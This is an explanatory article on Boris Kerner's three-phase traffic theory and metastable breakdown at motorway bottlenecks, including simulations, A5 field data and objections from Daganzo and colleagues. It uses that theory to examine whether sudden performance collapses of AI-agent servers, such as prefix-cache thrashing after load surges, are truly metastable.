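# Metastable breakdown in Kerner's traffic theory as a model for sudden failure of deployed AI systems

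## What is being compared, and the terms needed

The physicist Boris Kerner developed three-phase traffic theory between 1996 and 2002 to explain how motorway traffic changes from free-moving to congested. Its central idea is that heavy traffic can keep flowing freely in a fragile condition, which physicists call metastable, until a disturbance above a critical size causes lasting congestion. Since 2021 computer scientists have described a similar pattern in large computer systems, which they call "metastable failure", and in November 2026 two research groups reported it on servers that run AI agents. The two fields use the word "metastable" for different things, so careful definitions are needed to decide whether the two patterns share a structure and whether other sudden failures of AI systems share it too.

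The first of two events that show the likeness between traffic breakdown and sudden AI failure happened on Monday 15 April 1996, where an on-ramp joins the southbound A5, a three-lane motorway in Germany. In *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow*, Kerner, Koller and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the event from road detector data. From 06:00, waves of slightly heavier and slower traffic, with more lorries than usual, passed through the merge without causing a breakdown. At 06:39 another wave of the same kind arrived, and traffic at the merge broke down. The wave continued downstream unchanged, while the congestion stayed at the merge.

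The other event took place in a laboratory. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the rate at which new tasks reached an agent server for ten minutes, then returned it to a level the server had handled easily. Over the following hour, the server's useful output was about 88% lower than in a matching run without the surge.

### Flow, density and capacity

Traffic engineers describe a road by its flow rate (vehicles passing a point per hour) and its density (vehicles per kilometre of road). The two are linked by speed:

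flow rate = density × speed

A flow of 6,000 vehicles an hour can mean 60 vehicles per kilometre moving at 100 km/h, or 150 per kilometre moving at 40 km/h. The roadside count is the same in both cases, but at the lower speed drivers take 2.5 times as long to cover the same distance.

In free flow, drivers can move at about the speed they choose. Congested traffic is slower and denser, and it usually begins at a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp, an off-ramp or roadworks. *Possible explanations of phase transitions in highway traffic* (Daganzo, Cassidy and Bertini, 1999) distinguishes the two by how a small disturbance travels, which is only forwards in free flow but can also be back upstream in congested traffic. The paper compares a motorway to a crowd at a ticket window, where someone who dawdles on the way out after buying a ticket delays nobody in the queue, but someone who hesitates inside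 the queue holds up everyone behind.

Kerner divides congested traffic into synchronized flow and wide moving jams. In synchronized flow, the downstream front (where drivers leave the congestion and speed up) usually stays fixed at a bottleneck. A wide moving jam travels upstream as a whole and passes through bottlenecks. Kerner uses "traffic breakdown" to mean the sharp fall in speed when free flow at a bottleneck turns into synchronized flow.

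Capacity is where his theory departs most from ordinary usage. A glossary of freeway terms from the University of Idaho defines capacity as a single number, the most vehicles one can reasonably expect to cross a section in a given period under the prevailing conditions. Kerner replaces the number with a range. Writing q for the flow rate at the bottleneck, free flow is metastable whenever

C_min ≤ q < C_max

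where C_min and C_max are the minimum and maximum capacity. Below the minimum, a disturbance cannot set off a breakdown. Between the two, free flow may last all morning or may end in the next minute, depending on which disturbances happen to arrive.

### Metastability and hysteresis

Supercooled water is the familiar physical case. Clean, still water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point, and then turn to ice within moments if someone drops in a crystal of ice. Tiny crystals also form by chance in such water, and most of them melt again. The textbook explanation weighs two energies. A crystal of radius r costs energy in proportion to its surface and releases energy in proportion to its volume, so the net change is

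ΔE = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

with γ the cost per unit of surface and g the gain per unit of volume. This expression rises at first, peaks at r = 2γ/g, and falls from there on. A crystal smaller than the peak radius lowers its energy by melting, and a larger one by growing. That radius is the size of the critical nucleus. As the water gets colder g increases, so the critical nucleus shrinks, and chance alone becomes more likely to supply one.

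*Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (Kerner, 2016) defines metastable free flow in the same terms: a small enough disturbance in speed, density or flow decays, while a nucleus is a local, short-lived disturbance that leads to breakdown. The breakdown is spontaneous if the nucleus arises by itself, as on the A5. Kerner and colleagues call it induced if the nucleus comes from outside, for instance when a jam from further down the road backs up into the bottleneck.

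The same glass of water illustrates hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on its past as well as its present load. At −5 °C, water cooled from room temperature may still be liquid, while ice warmed from freezer temperature is still solid. Whether the glass holds liquid water or ice therefore depends on how it reached −5 °C as well as on the temperature itself.

The analogy with freezing water is limited because a motorway or a server has no equivalent of the energy that makes ice the stable state below freezing. Vehicles and tasks keep arriving from outside, and both the good state and the bad one exist only while they do. Metastable states and nuclei also occur in systems driven from outside, so the idea of a threshold still applies, but the formula for the threshold's size does not.

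### Agent sessions and the prefix cache

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run a program or search a folder, and act on the results. An agent session is one task from start to finish, made up of many separate calls to the model with tool use in between. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call sends the whole conversation again, including the instructions, everything the model has written and every tool result.

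In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found a median of 42 calls per session in public records of coding agents. Each call adds about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a conversation that reaches 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. In the workload that Lu and colleagues used, 98% of the tokens in a typical prompt were already in the previous call.

Servers exploit this repetition with a prefix cache, which stores the processed form of a conversation so that the next call need not recompute it. It is called a "prefix" cache because only the text from the beginning up to the first difference can be reused. Huang and Liu estimate that a conversation of 21,600 tokens takes about 0.15 seconds to process when the earlier part is in the cache and about 2 seconds when it is not. The hit ratio, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache, is therefore close to a measure of how fast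 the server can work.

When the cache fills up, the server discards whatever it has gone longest without using. In Huang and Liu's main set-up, the cache held 400,000 tokens, enough for about 18 sessions of average length. The working set is the combined context of all active sessions, including those waiting for a tool to finish. Once it outgrows the cache, the server tends to discard a session's context shortly before that session's next call. Calls then slow down and sessions take longer to finish, so more of them are active at once and the working set grows further.

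### Metastable failure in computing

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure", drawing on years of experience with large systems. In such a failure, a trigger, such as a spike in load or the loss of some machines, pushes the system into a degraded state, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) restates the framework as three states a system can be in: stable, vulnerable (working normally, but a trigger could make it fail) and metastable failure. Brooker (2021), in an otherwise warm review, complained that the 2021 paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers had long known such problems.

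In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but not a large enough one. Physicists use the term for the good state that could collapse, such as supercooled water or free flow in heavy traffic, whereas Bronson's "metastable failure" is the bad state after the collapse. Kerner's metastable free flow corresponds to the vulnerable state in computing, and his synchronized flow corresponds to the metastable failure.

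*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy model of the mechanism that can be worked through by hand. A server clears three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, users lose patience and send duplicates, one for each request above four and at most three per round. If eight requests arrive at once and no new users follow, the queue runs 8, 5, 5, 3, 1, 0. If ten arrive instead, seven are waiting after one round. From then on, the server clears three requests each round and users send three duplicates, so the queue stays at seven forever, even with no new users.

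In the same equations, a steady trickle of genuine requests lowers the queue length needed to trap the server. The threshold is ten with no new requests, eight with one per round, and six with two per round. The server could easily handle either trickle if it started with an empty queue.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also offer a strict definition. It compares two copies of a system, one fresh and one that has been through some finite disturbance, which receive the same input from then on. If there is some input for which their outputs never stop differing, the disturbed copy is in a metastable state. They prove that this requires feedback, meaning some quantity that depends on its own earlier value. They also show that feedback is not enough, because an ordinary queue has feedback (today's backlog depends on yesterday's) but no metastable state. This matters when reading accounts of AI failures,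 because it is often easy to identify a harmful feedback loop and much harder to show that it was strong enough to keep the system from recovering.

### Five tests

A system that breaks down in the way Kerner describes should pass five tests.

1. The same load supports two lasting states, one good and one degraded. The best evidence is a pair of runs with identical arrivals, only one of which had a disturbance in its past.
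2. Small disturbances decay and large ones grow. There should be surges or waves that the system absorbed, as well as the one that it did not.
3. The degraded state outlasts its trigger, and outlasts any work the trigger left behind.
4. The critical disturbance, the smallest one that grows at a given load, shrinks as the load rises.
5. Unprovoked breakdown becomes likelier as the load rises, because ordinary random variation is then more often large enough to act as the nucleus.

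More frequent breakdowns at higher load are weak evidence of metastability by themselves, because a system with one fixed capacity and irregular arrivals will also exceed that capacity more often as the average load rises. Two lasting states at the same load are stronger evidence, because they are much harder to explain any other way.

A further claim, often made alongside the five, is that aggregate signals such as average speed or processor utilization warn too late. Lu and colleagues report that the usual measures on their server showed ample spare capacity before the surge. But this further claim is logically separate from the five, because a metastable system could in principle give good warning to someone measuring the right thing, and a system that is not metastable can fail without warning.

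### Overload and steep but reversible drops

Plain overload is the condition most often mistaken for a metastable breakdown. Work arrives faster than the system can handle it, and a backlog builds up. The backlog drains once arrivals fall back below capacity, but it may drain slowly, so an hour of poor service after a surge is not enough to show that the system was trapped in a degraded state.

Huang and Liu tested directly whether leftover work from the burst could explain the degradation. They switched the prefix cache off, lowered the base load to suit the slower server, and injected a burst of about 16 extra sessions. The backlog rose to between 17 and 43 sessions and then fell. Two of the four runs ended level with matching runs without a burst, and the other two were still draining. With the cache on, all the extra sessions had finished in 7 of 11 degraded runs, yet the hit ratio was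 still only 0.10 to 0.12, which leftover work from the burst cannot account for.

Even a very steep drop in performance can be reversible. On Lu and colleagues' server, the hit ratio slid from 0.95 to 0.80 as the working set grew, then fell to about 0.3 once the working set was roughly twice the size of the cache. If the hit ratio climbed back up the same curve when the working set shrank, there would be no trap. The trap arises because the low hit ratio makes the working set larger. An operator can tell the two cases apart by slowly raising the load past the drop and then lowering it again. If performance returns at the load where it was lost, the drop is reversible.

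Whether traffic breakdown is metastable is disputed. Daganzo and colleagues examined German data that Kerner had published with Hubert Rehborn, as well as data from Toronto and California. They concluded that queues form when arrivals exceed a bottleneck's capacity and then dissipate predictably. They also found that this capacity was reproducible from day to day. If they are right, a motorway breakdown is simply overload, and the best example for Kerner's model does not support it.

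### Earlier attempts to connect the two

No published work seems to apply Kerner's theory to failures of AI systems, so the comparison has to draw on separate literatures in traffic physics and computer systems. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) cites Kerner and involves language models, but its subject is road traffic.

The closest work is *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026), which takes its physics from lasers and optical devices with two stable states. It treats a running AI system as a queue of outputs waiting for someone or something to check them. Without feedback, the modelled system gets steadily worse as the load approaches the checking capacity. If unchecked outputs go back in and create more work, the system collapses abruptly, below full capacity and with hysteresis. If each unchecked output is reused at least once on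 average, reducing the load can no longer undo the collapse. In an experiment, a working pipeline with real processing times and deadlines collapsed close to the threshold the model predicted. Van Rooyen built the feedback rule into that pipeline, so the experiment supports the mathematics of such a loop but doesn't show how many deployed AI systems contain one.

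## How free traffic persists under heavy demand and then breaks down

In Kerner's theory, congestion sustains itself because slow traffic is dense, and dense traffic leaves drivers few openings to speed up again. Free traffic has larger gaps, which let drivers regain speed before a small slowdown spreads. Over a range of flow rates, either state can persist.

### The three phases

Older theories divide traffic into two phases, which *Revisiting Classical Two-phase and Kerner Three-phase Traffic Flow Theories* (2025) describes as a free phase and a jam phase of slow or stationary vehicles. Kerner divides congested traffic into synchronized flow, whose downstream front usually stays at a bottleneck, and wide moving jams, whose downstream front travels upstream through bottlenecks.

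Flow rate helps distinguish synchronized flow from a wide moving jam. According to *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, as many vehicles can pass a bottleneck in synchronized flow as passed it just before the breakdown, whereas the flow inside a wide moving jam is very small. Movement of the upstream front, where drivers join the congestion, does not distinguish them because the front can move in both cases.

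Kerner chose the word "synchronized" because speeds in neighbouring lanes tend to converge once drivers can no longer overtake freely. In his definition, the front is "usually" fixed because a patch of synchronized flow sometimes drifts upstream from where it formed.

### Why Kerner rejects overreaction

The explanation that Kerner opposes dates from 1958 to 1961, when researchers at General Motors and in Japan worked out how a small slowdown could grow. When the car in front brakes, a driver takes time to react. The gap shrinks in the meantime, so the driver brakes harder than the car in front did and ends up slower. The next driver does the same, and the slowdown deepens from car to car as it travels upstream. Kerner helped to develop this view in 1993, when he and a colleague showed that the process ends in a moving jam that forms directly out of free flow. Kerner and Klenov (2025), in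 *Microscopic features of the effect of vehicle overacceleration on traffic flow*, note that most of the simulation tools traffic engineers use still contain this instability.

Kerner's main objection to the overreaction explanation is that it accounts for moving jams rather than the initial breakdown. He argues that at real bottlenecks, free flow first turns into synchronized flow, and moving jams form later, if at all. He also points out that drivers overreact only when gaps are small. With more room, a driver can match the speed of a braking car without dropping below it, and Kerner holds that breakdown begins while drivers still have that room.

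Kerner (2023), in *Breakdown in vehicular traffic*, tried to settle whether overreaction causes breakdown by simulating traffic in which no driver overreacts. To check that he had removed overreaction, he made one car in dense traffic brake to a standstill for a second. None of the cars behind it had to stop, and no jam formed. Free flow at an on-ramp still broke down in this model, and still only after a large enough disturbance. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce breakdown without overreaction, which is a weaker claim than Kerner's conclusion that overreaction is not the cause of breakdown on real roads.

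In 2025 Kerner and Klenov put overreaction back, but only at speeds below 36 km/h. Free flow at the merge lasted about 24 minutes with or without it. After that, only the version with overreaction developed wide moving jams almost at once. The delays matched partly because of the set-up, since traffic fell below 36 km/h only after the breakdown had begun.

When Kerner and Klenov raised the ramp inflow from 568.5 to 600 vehicles an hour in the same experiment, free flow lasted only about 3 minutes. Jams then followed so quickly that the result looked like the output of an ordinary overreaction model. Someone who saw only the resulting congestion could not have told which of the two mechanisms had started it.

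### Speed adaptation and overacceleration

Kerner's own explanation rests on two opposing tendencies at any place where traffic has slowed, such as a merge.

Speed adaptation means slowing down to match a slower car ahead that the driver cannot pass. In the model from *Microscopic Theory of Traffic Flow Instability Governing Traffic Breakdown at Highway Bottlenecks* (2015), a driver matches the speed of the car ahead and does not care about the exact gap as long as it is safe. Kerner's 2023 model sets this range of gaps at one to three seconds, which is 25 to 75 metres at 90 km/h. Speed adaptation passes a slowdown from one driver to the next without making it deeper. If nothing opposed speed adaptation, the slowdown behind every merging car would spread upstream.

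Overacceleration means speeding up out of a slowdown to regain free flow, for example by overtaking. A driver stuck behind a car that has just merged moves into the faster lane and accelerates, and the space left behind lets the next driver accelerate too. The lane change also slows down whoever is approaching in the faster lane, so it both helps and hinders free flow.

Kerner uses "over-acceleration" to mean acceleration whose probability drops abruptly when free flow turns into synchronized flow. The term does not mean that drivers accelerate too much. At the same flow rate, synchronized traffic is slower and therefore denser, so drivers get in each other's way when they try to speed up. The abrupt drop is Kerner's central hypothesis, which he first published in 1999.

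This jump makes free flow metastable. After a slight slowdown, drivers still have a good chance of speeding up again, so the slowdown stays small. A larger slowdown turns the surrounding traffic into synchronized flow, where drivers are less likely to speed up. Speed adaptation then outweighs overacceleration, drivers arriving from behind also slow down, and the gaps stay too short for anyone to speed up. If the chance of speeding up fell only gradually as traffic slowed, traffic could settle at a single speed for each level of demand.

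Kerner and Klenov simulated traffic without overacceleration on a single-lane road carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour. Even 100 merging vehicles an hour caused a slowdown that spread upstream. Speeds fell further as more vehicles merged, with no threshold and no metastable state.

In Kerner's theory, overacceleration is whatever acceleration behaviour makes free flow metastable, so it causes metastability by definition. The claim that could be false is that some identifiable manoeuvre becomes abruptly rarer when traffic breaks down. Researchers can test this by counting lane changes, for example.

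### A rule with a threshold

The first models of Kerner's theory, from 2002 onwards, represented overacceleration as a matter of chance. In the 2015 model, for example, a driver in synchronized flow sometimes speeds up even though the car ahead does not, and does so more often at higher speeds. In 2023 Kerner replaced chance with a fixed rule, which the 2025 paper adopts and extends:

a_OA = αΘ(v − v_syn)

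Here a_OA is the extra acceleration, v is the vehicle's speed and v_syn is a threshold speed. Θ is a step function, equal to 0 when the value in brackets is negative and 1 otherwise. A driver at or above the threshold speed therefore adds an acceleration α to the acceleration they would otherwise have, and a driver below it adds nothing. The 2023 paper uses α = 1 m/s² and a threshold of 80 km/h. In the 2025 version, α increases with the gap to the car ahead.

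Within the range of gaps where speed adaptation operates, a vehicle's total acceleration is

a = K(v_ahead − v) + a_OA

where v_ahead is the speed of the car in front and K is 0.8 per second in the 2023 paper. Suppose that the car in front slows to 90 km/h. Above the threshold, the two terms cancel when the follower is going α/K = 1.25 m/s faster than the car in front, which is 4.5 km/h. The follower therefore slows only to 94.5 km/h, the next driver to 99, and the dip disappears within about seven cars, provided that each has enough time and room. If the car in front slows to 70 km/h instead, the follower drops below 80, loses the extra acceleration and settles at 70. So does everyone behind. Nobody has overreacted, but the slowdown no longer heals.

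Kerner simulated both kinds of disturbance at one merge under the same load. A single-lane road carried 2,250 vehicles an hour, and another 685 an hour joined at an on-ramp. The merging cars caused a permanent dip in speed at the ramp, but speeds there stayed above 80 km/h. Drivers accelerated out of the dip, and traffic upstream remained free. Kerner then added about 13 cars over two minutes at a second ramp three kilometres downstream. They created a patch of traffic slower than 80 km/h, which drifted upstream. When it reached the first ramp, synchronized flow formed there and stayed, although demand at that ramp had not changed.

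In Kerner's model, synchronized flow is also metastable, and a large enough burst of speed can return it to free flow. Kerner had one driver in uniform synchronized flow at 70 km/h accelerate for 6.5 seconds. The next driver reached 77.9 km/h, and the disturbance died out. When the acceleration lasted 7 seconds, the next driver reached 81.9 km/h, the cars behind sped up more and more, and free flow began to spread.

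Whether a dip below the threshold speed causes a breakdown depends on the length of the slow stretch as well as the depth of the dip. In the 2025 simulations, speeds at a merge fell to about 72 km/h on a single-lane road and 53 km/h on a two-lane road while traffic upstream was still free. The slow stretch was short, and drivers approaching it still had their extra acceleration. Drivers need more distance to brake to a lower speed, so the stretch below the threshold extends farther upstream as the dip deepens. Kerner and Klenov identify the critical nucleus as the last dip that stays at the merge before the next merging cars produce one that spreads.

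### The range of capacities

A modeller needs two experiments to find Kerner's minimum and maximum capacity, the two ends of the metastable range. To find the minimum, the modeller tries to start a breakdown with a short pulse of extra cars and repeats this at lower and lower demand until the congestion no longer lasts. To find the maximum, the modeller raises demand until free flow breaks down without a pulse.

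Kerner and Klenov did this for several versions of their model, each with 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane on the main road. Besides the threshold rule and lane changes, they studied another source of overacceleration, in which a driver who has braked hard for a merging car can speed up again as soon as that car pulls away, even before the gap is safe again. The table gives the ramp inflow, in vehicles an hour, at each end of the metastable range.

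| Road | Sources of overacceleration | Inflow at minimum capacity | Inflow at maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | None | No metastable range | No metastable range |
| One lane | Recovery after braking | 217 | 372 |
| One lane | Threshold rule | 293 | 648 |
| One lane | Threshold rule and recovery after braking | 280 | 807 |
| Two lanes | Lane changes and recovery after braking | 430 | 721 |
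| Two lanes | Lane changes and threshold rule | 517 | 1,142 |
| Two lanes | All three | 525 | 1,324 |

Kerner and Klenov draw attention to the last column, where stronger overacceleration raises the maximum flow the road can carry before breakdown. The minimum rises much less: on the single-lane road, adding the threshold rule to recovery after braking raises the maximum by 435 vehicles an hour and the minimum by only 63. Most of the extra traffic therefore flows in a metastable state, in which a large enough disturbance can end free flow.

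The difference between the two numbers is the size of the hysteresis. With both sources of overacceleration on the single-lane road, free flow persists up to an inflow of 807 vehicles an hour. After it breaks down, an operator relying only on lower demand would have to bring the inflow below 280 to be sure of clearing the congestion.

These simulations contain no random events, so free flow below the maximum lasts indefinitely unless the modeller disturbs it. On a real road, disturbances are constant. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* therefore puts the maximum capacity at the flow rate where breakdown becomes certain. At lower flow rates, the probability of a spontaneous breakdown in a given period equals the probability that a nucleus appears in that period.

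Kerner also claims that a bottleneck has infinitely many capacities at any moment. He defines a capacity as any flow rate at which a disturbance can induce a breakdown, and this includes every flow rate in the continuous range between the minimum and maximum capacities.

In Kerner's theory, two identical bottlenecks could face the same demand at the same moment, with one in free flow and the other congested, because only the congested one had experienced a large enough disturbance. Kerner therefore rejects the view, held by many engineers, that a bottleneck has one hidden limit at each moment and that traffic breaks down when demand exceeds it. Those engineers do accept that the limit varies at random with the weather and the mix of drivers.

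### Spontaneous and induced breakdown

The A5 breakdown of April 1996 counts as spontaneous because traffic had been free at the bottleneck and on both sides of it. Merging cars were already keeping speeds somewhat lower at the ramp, and a passing wave of slower traffic lowered them further. According to Kerner, the two dips together exceeded the critical size for a breakdown, although neither did so alone.

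In Kerner's simulation with 13 extra cars, the breakdown at the first ramp was induced, because the slow traffic had formed at another ramp. Many engineers would call this "spillover", meaning that a queue has backed up from one place into another. Kerner accepts that description while a passing jam is at the bottleneck. But a wide moving jam keeps travelling, and once it is far upstream it can no longer hold up traffic at the bottleneck. If synchronized flow remains there, as it did at the same A5 ramp on 22 March 2001, Kerner concludes that the bottleneck could have been in either free or synchronized flow at that flow rate. He treats induced breakdowns as his best evidence for this reason, and because the argument does not depend on differences between drivers or vehicles.

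### From synchronized flow to wide moving jams

In Kerner's theory, overreaction matters at a later stage, in slow synchronized flow. Gaps there are short enough for drivers to overreact, so a small slowdown can grow from car to car into a wide moving jam. Traffic in his theory therefore usually passes from free flow to synchronized flow and then to jams.

The later change, from synchronized flow to a wide moving jam, can reduce the number of vehicles that get through. Synchronized flow may carry as much traffic as the free flow before it, but the maximum flow out of a wide moving jam is considerably smaller than the maximum in synchronized flow. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* gives this as one reason a congested bottleneck often discharges fewer vehicles than it carried before the breakdown.

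Synchronized flow can also end without a fall in demand. In Kerner and Klenov's simulations of a busy two-lane road, free flow returned after a chance sequence of lane changes set off a growing wave of higher speed. The recovery lasted a long time with 500 vehicles an hour joining from the ramp, but traffic soon broke down again with 495. The shorter recovery at a slightly lower inflow suggests that the outcome depended on the details of individual manoeuvres.

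### Traffic made up of automated vehicles

Among machines, Kerner's theory applies literally only to automated vehicles. All his results on them come from simulations, because no motorway yet carries only automated traffic.

Kerner (2023), in *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic*, simulated a two-lane motorway on which every car used the same adaptive cruise control (ACC), a system that tries to keep a set time gap to the car ahead. The controller follows a 1959 formula with no threshold speed, so Kerner did not build the drop in overacceleration into the model. This makes the result more informative than the simulations with the threshold rule.

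Traffic stayed free at a total flow of 5,862 vehicles an hour. Kerner then added six cars at the on-ramp over two minutes, and congestion formed. It lasted long after the inflow had returned to its earlier level. Lane changes out of the slower lane fell from 6.1 to 2.8 a minute.

The simulation's settings explain why. A car changing lanes had to leave 0.2 seconds to the car in front and 0.6 seconds to the car behind. At 120 km/h, that requires a gap of about 34 metres, including 7.5 metres for the car itself. The average gap in free flow was larger, at about 39 metres. In synchronized flow, the average time gap shrank to about one second. At 60 km/h, for example, that is 17 metres, which is less than the 21 metres needed for a lane change.

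The metastable range was narrow, from 5,792 to 5,868 vehicles an hour. At the lower end, Kerner started a lasting breakdown with a pulse of about 21 extra cars over five minutes. Just below the range, at 5,772 vehicles an hour, a slightly larger pulse caused congestion that dissolved. In heavier traffic, 6 extra cars were enough to cause a lasting breakdown, but he did not look for the smallest sufficient pulse at each flow, so this is only weak evidence that the critical disturbance shrinks as traffic gets heavier. Above the range, traffic broke down without a pulse, after 51 minutes when demand was 3 vehicles an hour over the maximum and after 5 minutes when it was 54 over. In another run, inside the metastable range, one car with a top speed of 110 km/h instead of 120 caused a breakdown as it passed the merge, much as the waves of slower traffic did on the A5.

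Engineers usually try to make automated traffic smooth through string stability, meaning that a braking disturbance weakens as it passes down a line of cars. This removes the machine equivalent of overreaction. Kerner found metastable free flow both with and without string stability. Increasing the time gap to 1.5 seconds did not remove the metastability either, although it then appeared at much lower flow rates.

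A change to the lane-changing rules had a larger effect. Kerner added a condition that stopped a slow car from pulling out if this would force a faster car behind it to brake hard. The maximum capacity hardly changed, but the minimum capacity fell to about 5,502 vehicles an hour, which widened the metastable range from 76 to about 364 vehicles an hour. The new condition kept the left lane free, but cars in the congested right lane could no longer move into it, so breakdown became possible at lower demand.

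With this condition, wide moving jams also formed out of synchronized flow, spontaneously at high inflows and after a pulse at lower ones. In very heavy traffic, a pulse of about 40 cars produced a jam directly out of free flow. Kerner's theory therefore allows this transition, which the overreaction models describe, but he denies that traffic normally breaks down this way.

Kerner's simulations support a narrower claim than his statement that the drop in overacceleration through lane-changing is a universal feature of vehicular traffic. On a single-lane road, where vehicles cannot change lanes, the metastable range under the same controller was only about 5 vehicles an hour wide. The effect therefore depends almost entirely on the lane-changing rules, which he took from models of human drivers. Vehicles that coordinated their merging could follow quite different rules.

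In the simulations in *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, automated vehicles that share the road with human drivers can make breakdown less likely or more likely, depending on the vehicles' settings. A share of about 5% can be enough to make it more likely, even if the vehicles are string-stable. Kerner and Klenov say that their 2025 findings, including that stronger overacceleration raises the maximum capacity, apply to human drivers, automated vehicles and mixtures of the two.

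*Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) compares ordinary ACC with an alternative called TPACC, for which Kerner has filed patents. A TPACC vehicle matches the speed of the car ahead anywhere within a range of safe gaps, as human drivers do in his theory, instead of aiming for a fixed time gap. Over a wide range of settings, ordinary ACC vehicles could start a breakdown and reduce capacity, while TPACC vehicles with the same settings did not start one. But when Kerner simulated a road with only TPACC vehicles, about seven extra cars over two minutes still caused lasting congestion.

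## Field evidence for critical disturbances, and the objections to Kerner's theory

Most of the thresholds described so far come from simulations, where a modeller can build them in. The main evidence that real motorways have them is the 2015 study in which Kerner and colleagues reconstructed the A5 breakdown of April 1996. The study covers more than 160 breakdowns that detectors recorded at on-ramps and off-ramps on German motorways between 1996 and 2014.

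### Waves of slow vehicles

Detectors on the A5 stand between 0.4 and 1.7 kilometres apart. Every minute, each one reports how many vehicles passed in each lane, their average speed, and how many of them were long. Most long vehicles are lorries, which have a limit of 80 km/h on German motorways and usually drive at 80 to 90. Kerner and colleagues subtracted a 20-minute moving average from these records to remove the gradual build-up of the rush hour.

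Short-lived waves remained, like those that passed the A5 merge in 1996. They travelled downstream at 85 to 88 km/h, the average speed of the lorries. Lorries bunching up in the right lane probably cause these waves. Cars pull out to pass the bunch and move back afterwards, so the left lane is busier and slower alongside it. The lane-by-lane records fit this explanation, since the share of lorries fluctuates mostly in the right lane, while flow and speed fluctuate mostly in the left. One-minute averages cannot show individual lane changes, so Kerner and colleagues relied on a simulation with a single slow vehicle for that part of the explanation.

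On 3 September 1998, some waves travelled the whole length of a 25-kilometre stretch of road. Traffic was always somewhat slower at three bottlenecks, near an off-ramp and two on-ramps. For most of an hour, wave after wave passed all three without lasting effect. Then one reached the off-ramp, and traffic broke down there. Kerner and colleagues never saw a breakdown start between the bottlenecks, although the same waves passed through those sections. In most of the 160 cases, breakdown began when a wave reached a permanent bottleneck.

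These records show that traffic absorbed some disturbances but not others, as expected if a disturbance must reach a critical size to cause breakdown. The evidence is weak because Kerner and colleagues infer that critical size from the outcome and have no independent measurement of it. They reason that the harmless waves must have been smaller than the critical wave at that flow rate, and that the wave before each breakdown must have been at least that large. A stronger test would measure every wave at a given flow rate and check whether breakdowns follow the largest ones.

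### Two jams at the same ramp

A moving jam should be a more reliable trigger than a wave because vehicles inside it move so slowly. According to Kerner and colleagues, a jam that reaches a bottleneck always sets off a breakdown there if the flow rate is above the minimum capacity.

The jam that induced a breakdown at the A5 ramp on 22 March 2001 had passed the ramp by about 07:07, but synchronized flow stayed there for a long time, with free flow downstream. When another jam passed through the same ramp on 23 June 1998, free flow returned at the ramp and at the detectors on either side of it.

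Kerner and colleagues conclude that the flow rate in 1998 was below the minimum capacity. Their only evidence is that no congestion remained, which is what the minimum capacity is supposed to explain. The theory does make a testable prediction. Across many jams passing the same ramp, there should be a flow rate below which no jam leaves congestion behind and above which nearly every jam does, allowing for some variation with weather and the share of lorries.

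The 2001 case also has a more ordinary explanation. Traffic usually builds up around seven on a weekday morning, so demand may have been about to exceed the ramp's capacity anyway. Ruling this out would require showing that demand stayed at a level the ramp could carry in free flow for just as long.

### How the chance of breakdown rises with traffic

Kerner and colleagues also estimated how often free flow breaks down at different flow rates. They averaged the flow over 15-minute intervals and sorted the results into bands 940 vehicles an hour wide. For each band, they divided the number of breakdowns by the number of flow rates observed. An S-shaped curve fits the results well:

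P = 1 / (1 + exp[α(q_P − q)])

Here q is the flow rate across all three lanes, q_P is the flow rate at which the probability reaches one half, and 1/α sets how gradually the curve rises. At one on-ramp, where breakdowns occurred on 56 days, the fitted values are q_P = 6,800 and 1/α = 456 vehicles an hour. At an off-ramp on the same stretch, where breakdowns occurred on 89 days, they are q_P = 6,600 and 1/α = 643 vehicles an hour.

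At 6,000 vehicles an hour, for example, the exponent for the on-ramp is 800/456 = 1.75. The exponential is about 5.8, so P = 1/6.8, or 15%.

| Flow rate (vehicles an hour) | Chance of breakdown at the on-ramp | Chance of breakdown at the off-ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 6,000 | 15% | 28% |
| 7,000 | 61% | 65% |

If successive 15-minute intervals were independent, a 15% chance of breakdown in each would mean free flow lasts an hour only about half the time.

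The real probabilities are probably lower, because every set of data in the calculation contained a breakdown, and busy mornings on which traffic stayed free were left out. The fitted on-ramp curve also climbs from 10% to 90% over about 2,000 vehicles an hour, which is little more than the width of two bands, so its exact shape depends a good deal on the choice of formula.

Metastability predicts a rising curve, but so does a simpler theory in which the bottleneck has no metastable state and its capacity varies at random from one 15-minute interval to the next. Suppose that capacity averages 6,800 vehicles an hour, with a standard deviation of about 830, and follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution. The same formula, with the same two numbers, then gives the chance that capacity falls below q, so the curve cannot be used to decide between the two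 theories.

### The case for ordinary overload

Daganzo and colleagues argued in 1999 that overload explains the breakdowns Kerner and Hubert Rehborn reported in 1997. At one German merge, speeds fell at 07:16 and stayed low for about two hours, which Kerner and Rehborn interpreted as self-sustaining congestion. Daganzo and colleagues noticed that the flow in the left lane downstream of the merge hardly changed when the queue formed, which is what one would expect if the merge was passing as many vehicles as it could.

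Kerner and Rehborn also described a disturbance that seemed to arise at random, away from any merge. Daganzo and colleagues pointed out that it began beside an off-ramp and that speeds were lowest in the lanes nearest the exit, which suggests the off-ramp was full. They had seen something similar in Hayward, California, in 1993, when a queue from an off-ramp spread across all the regular lanes. The congestion lasted more than an hour, although traffic upstream was well below saturation in most lanes.

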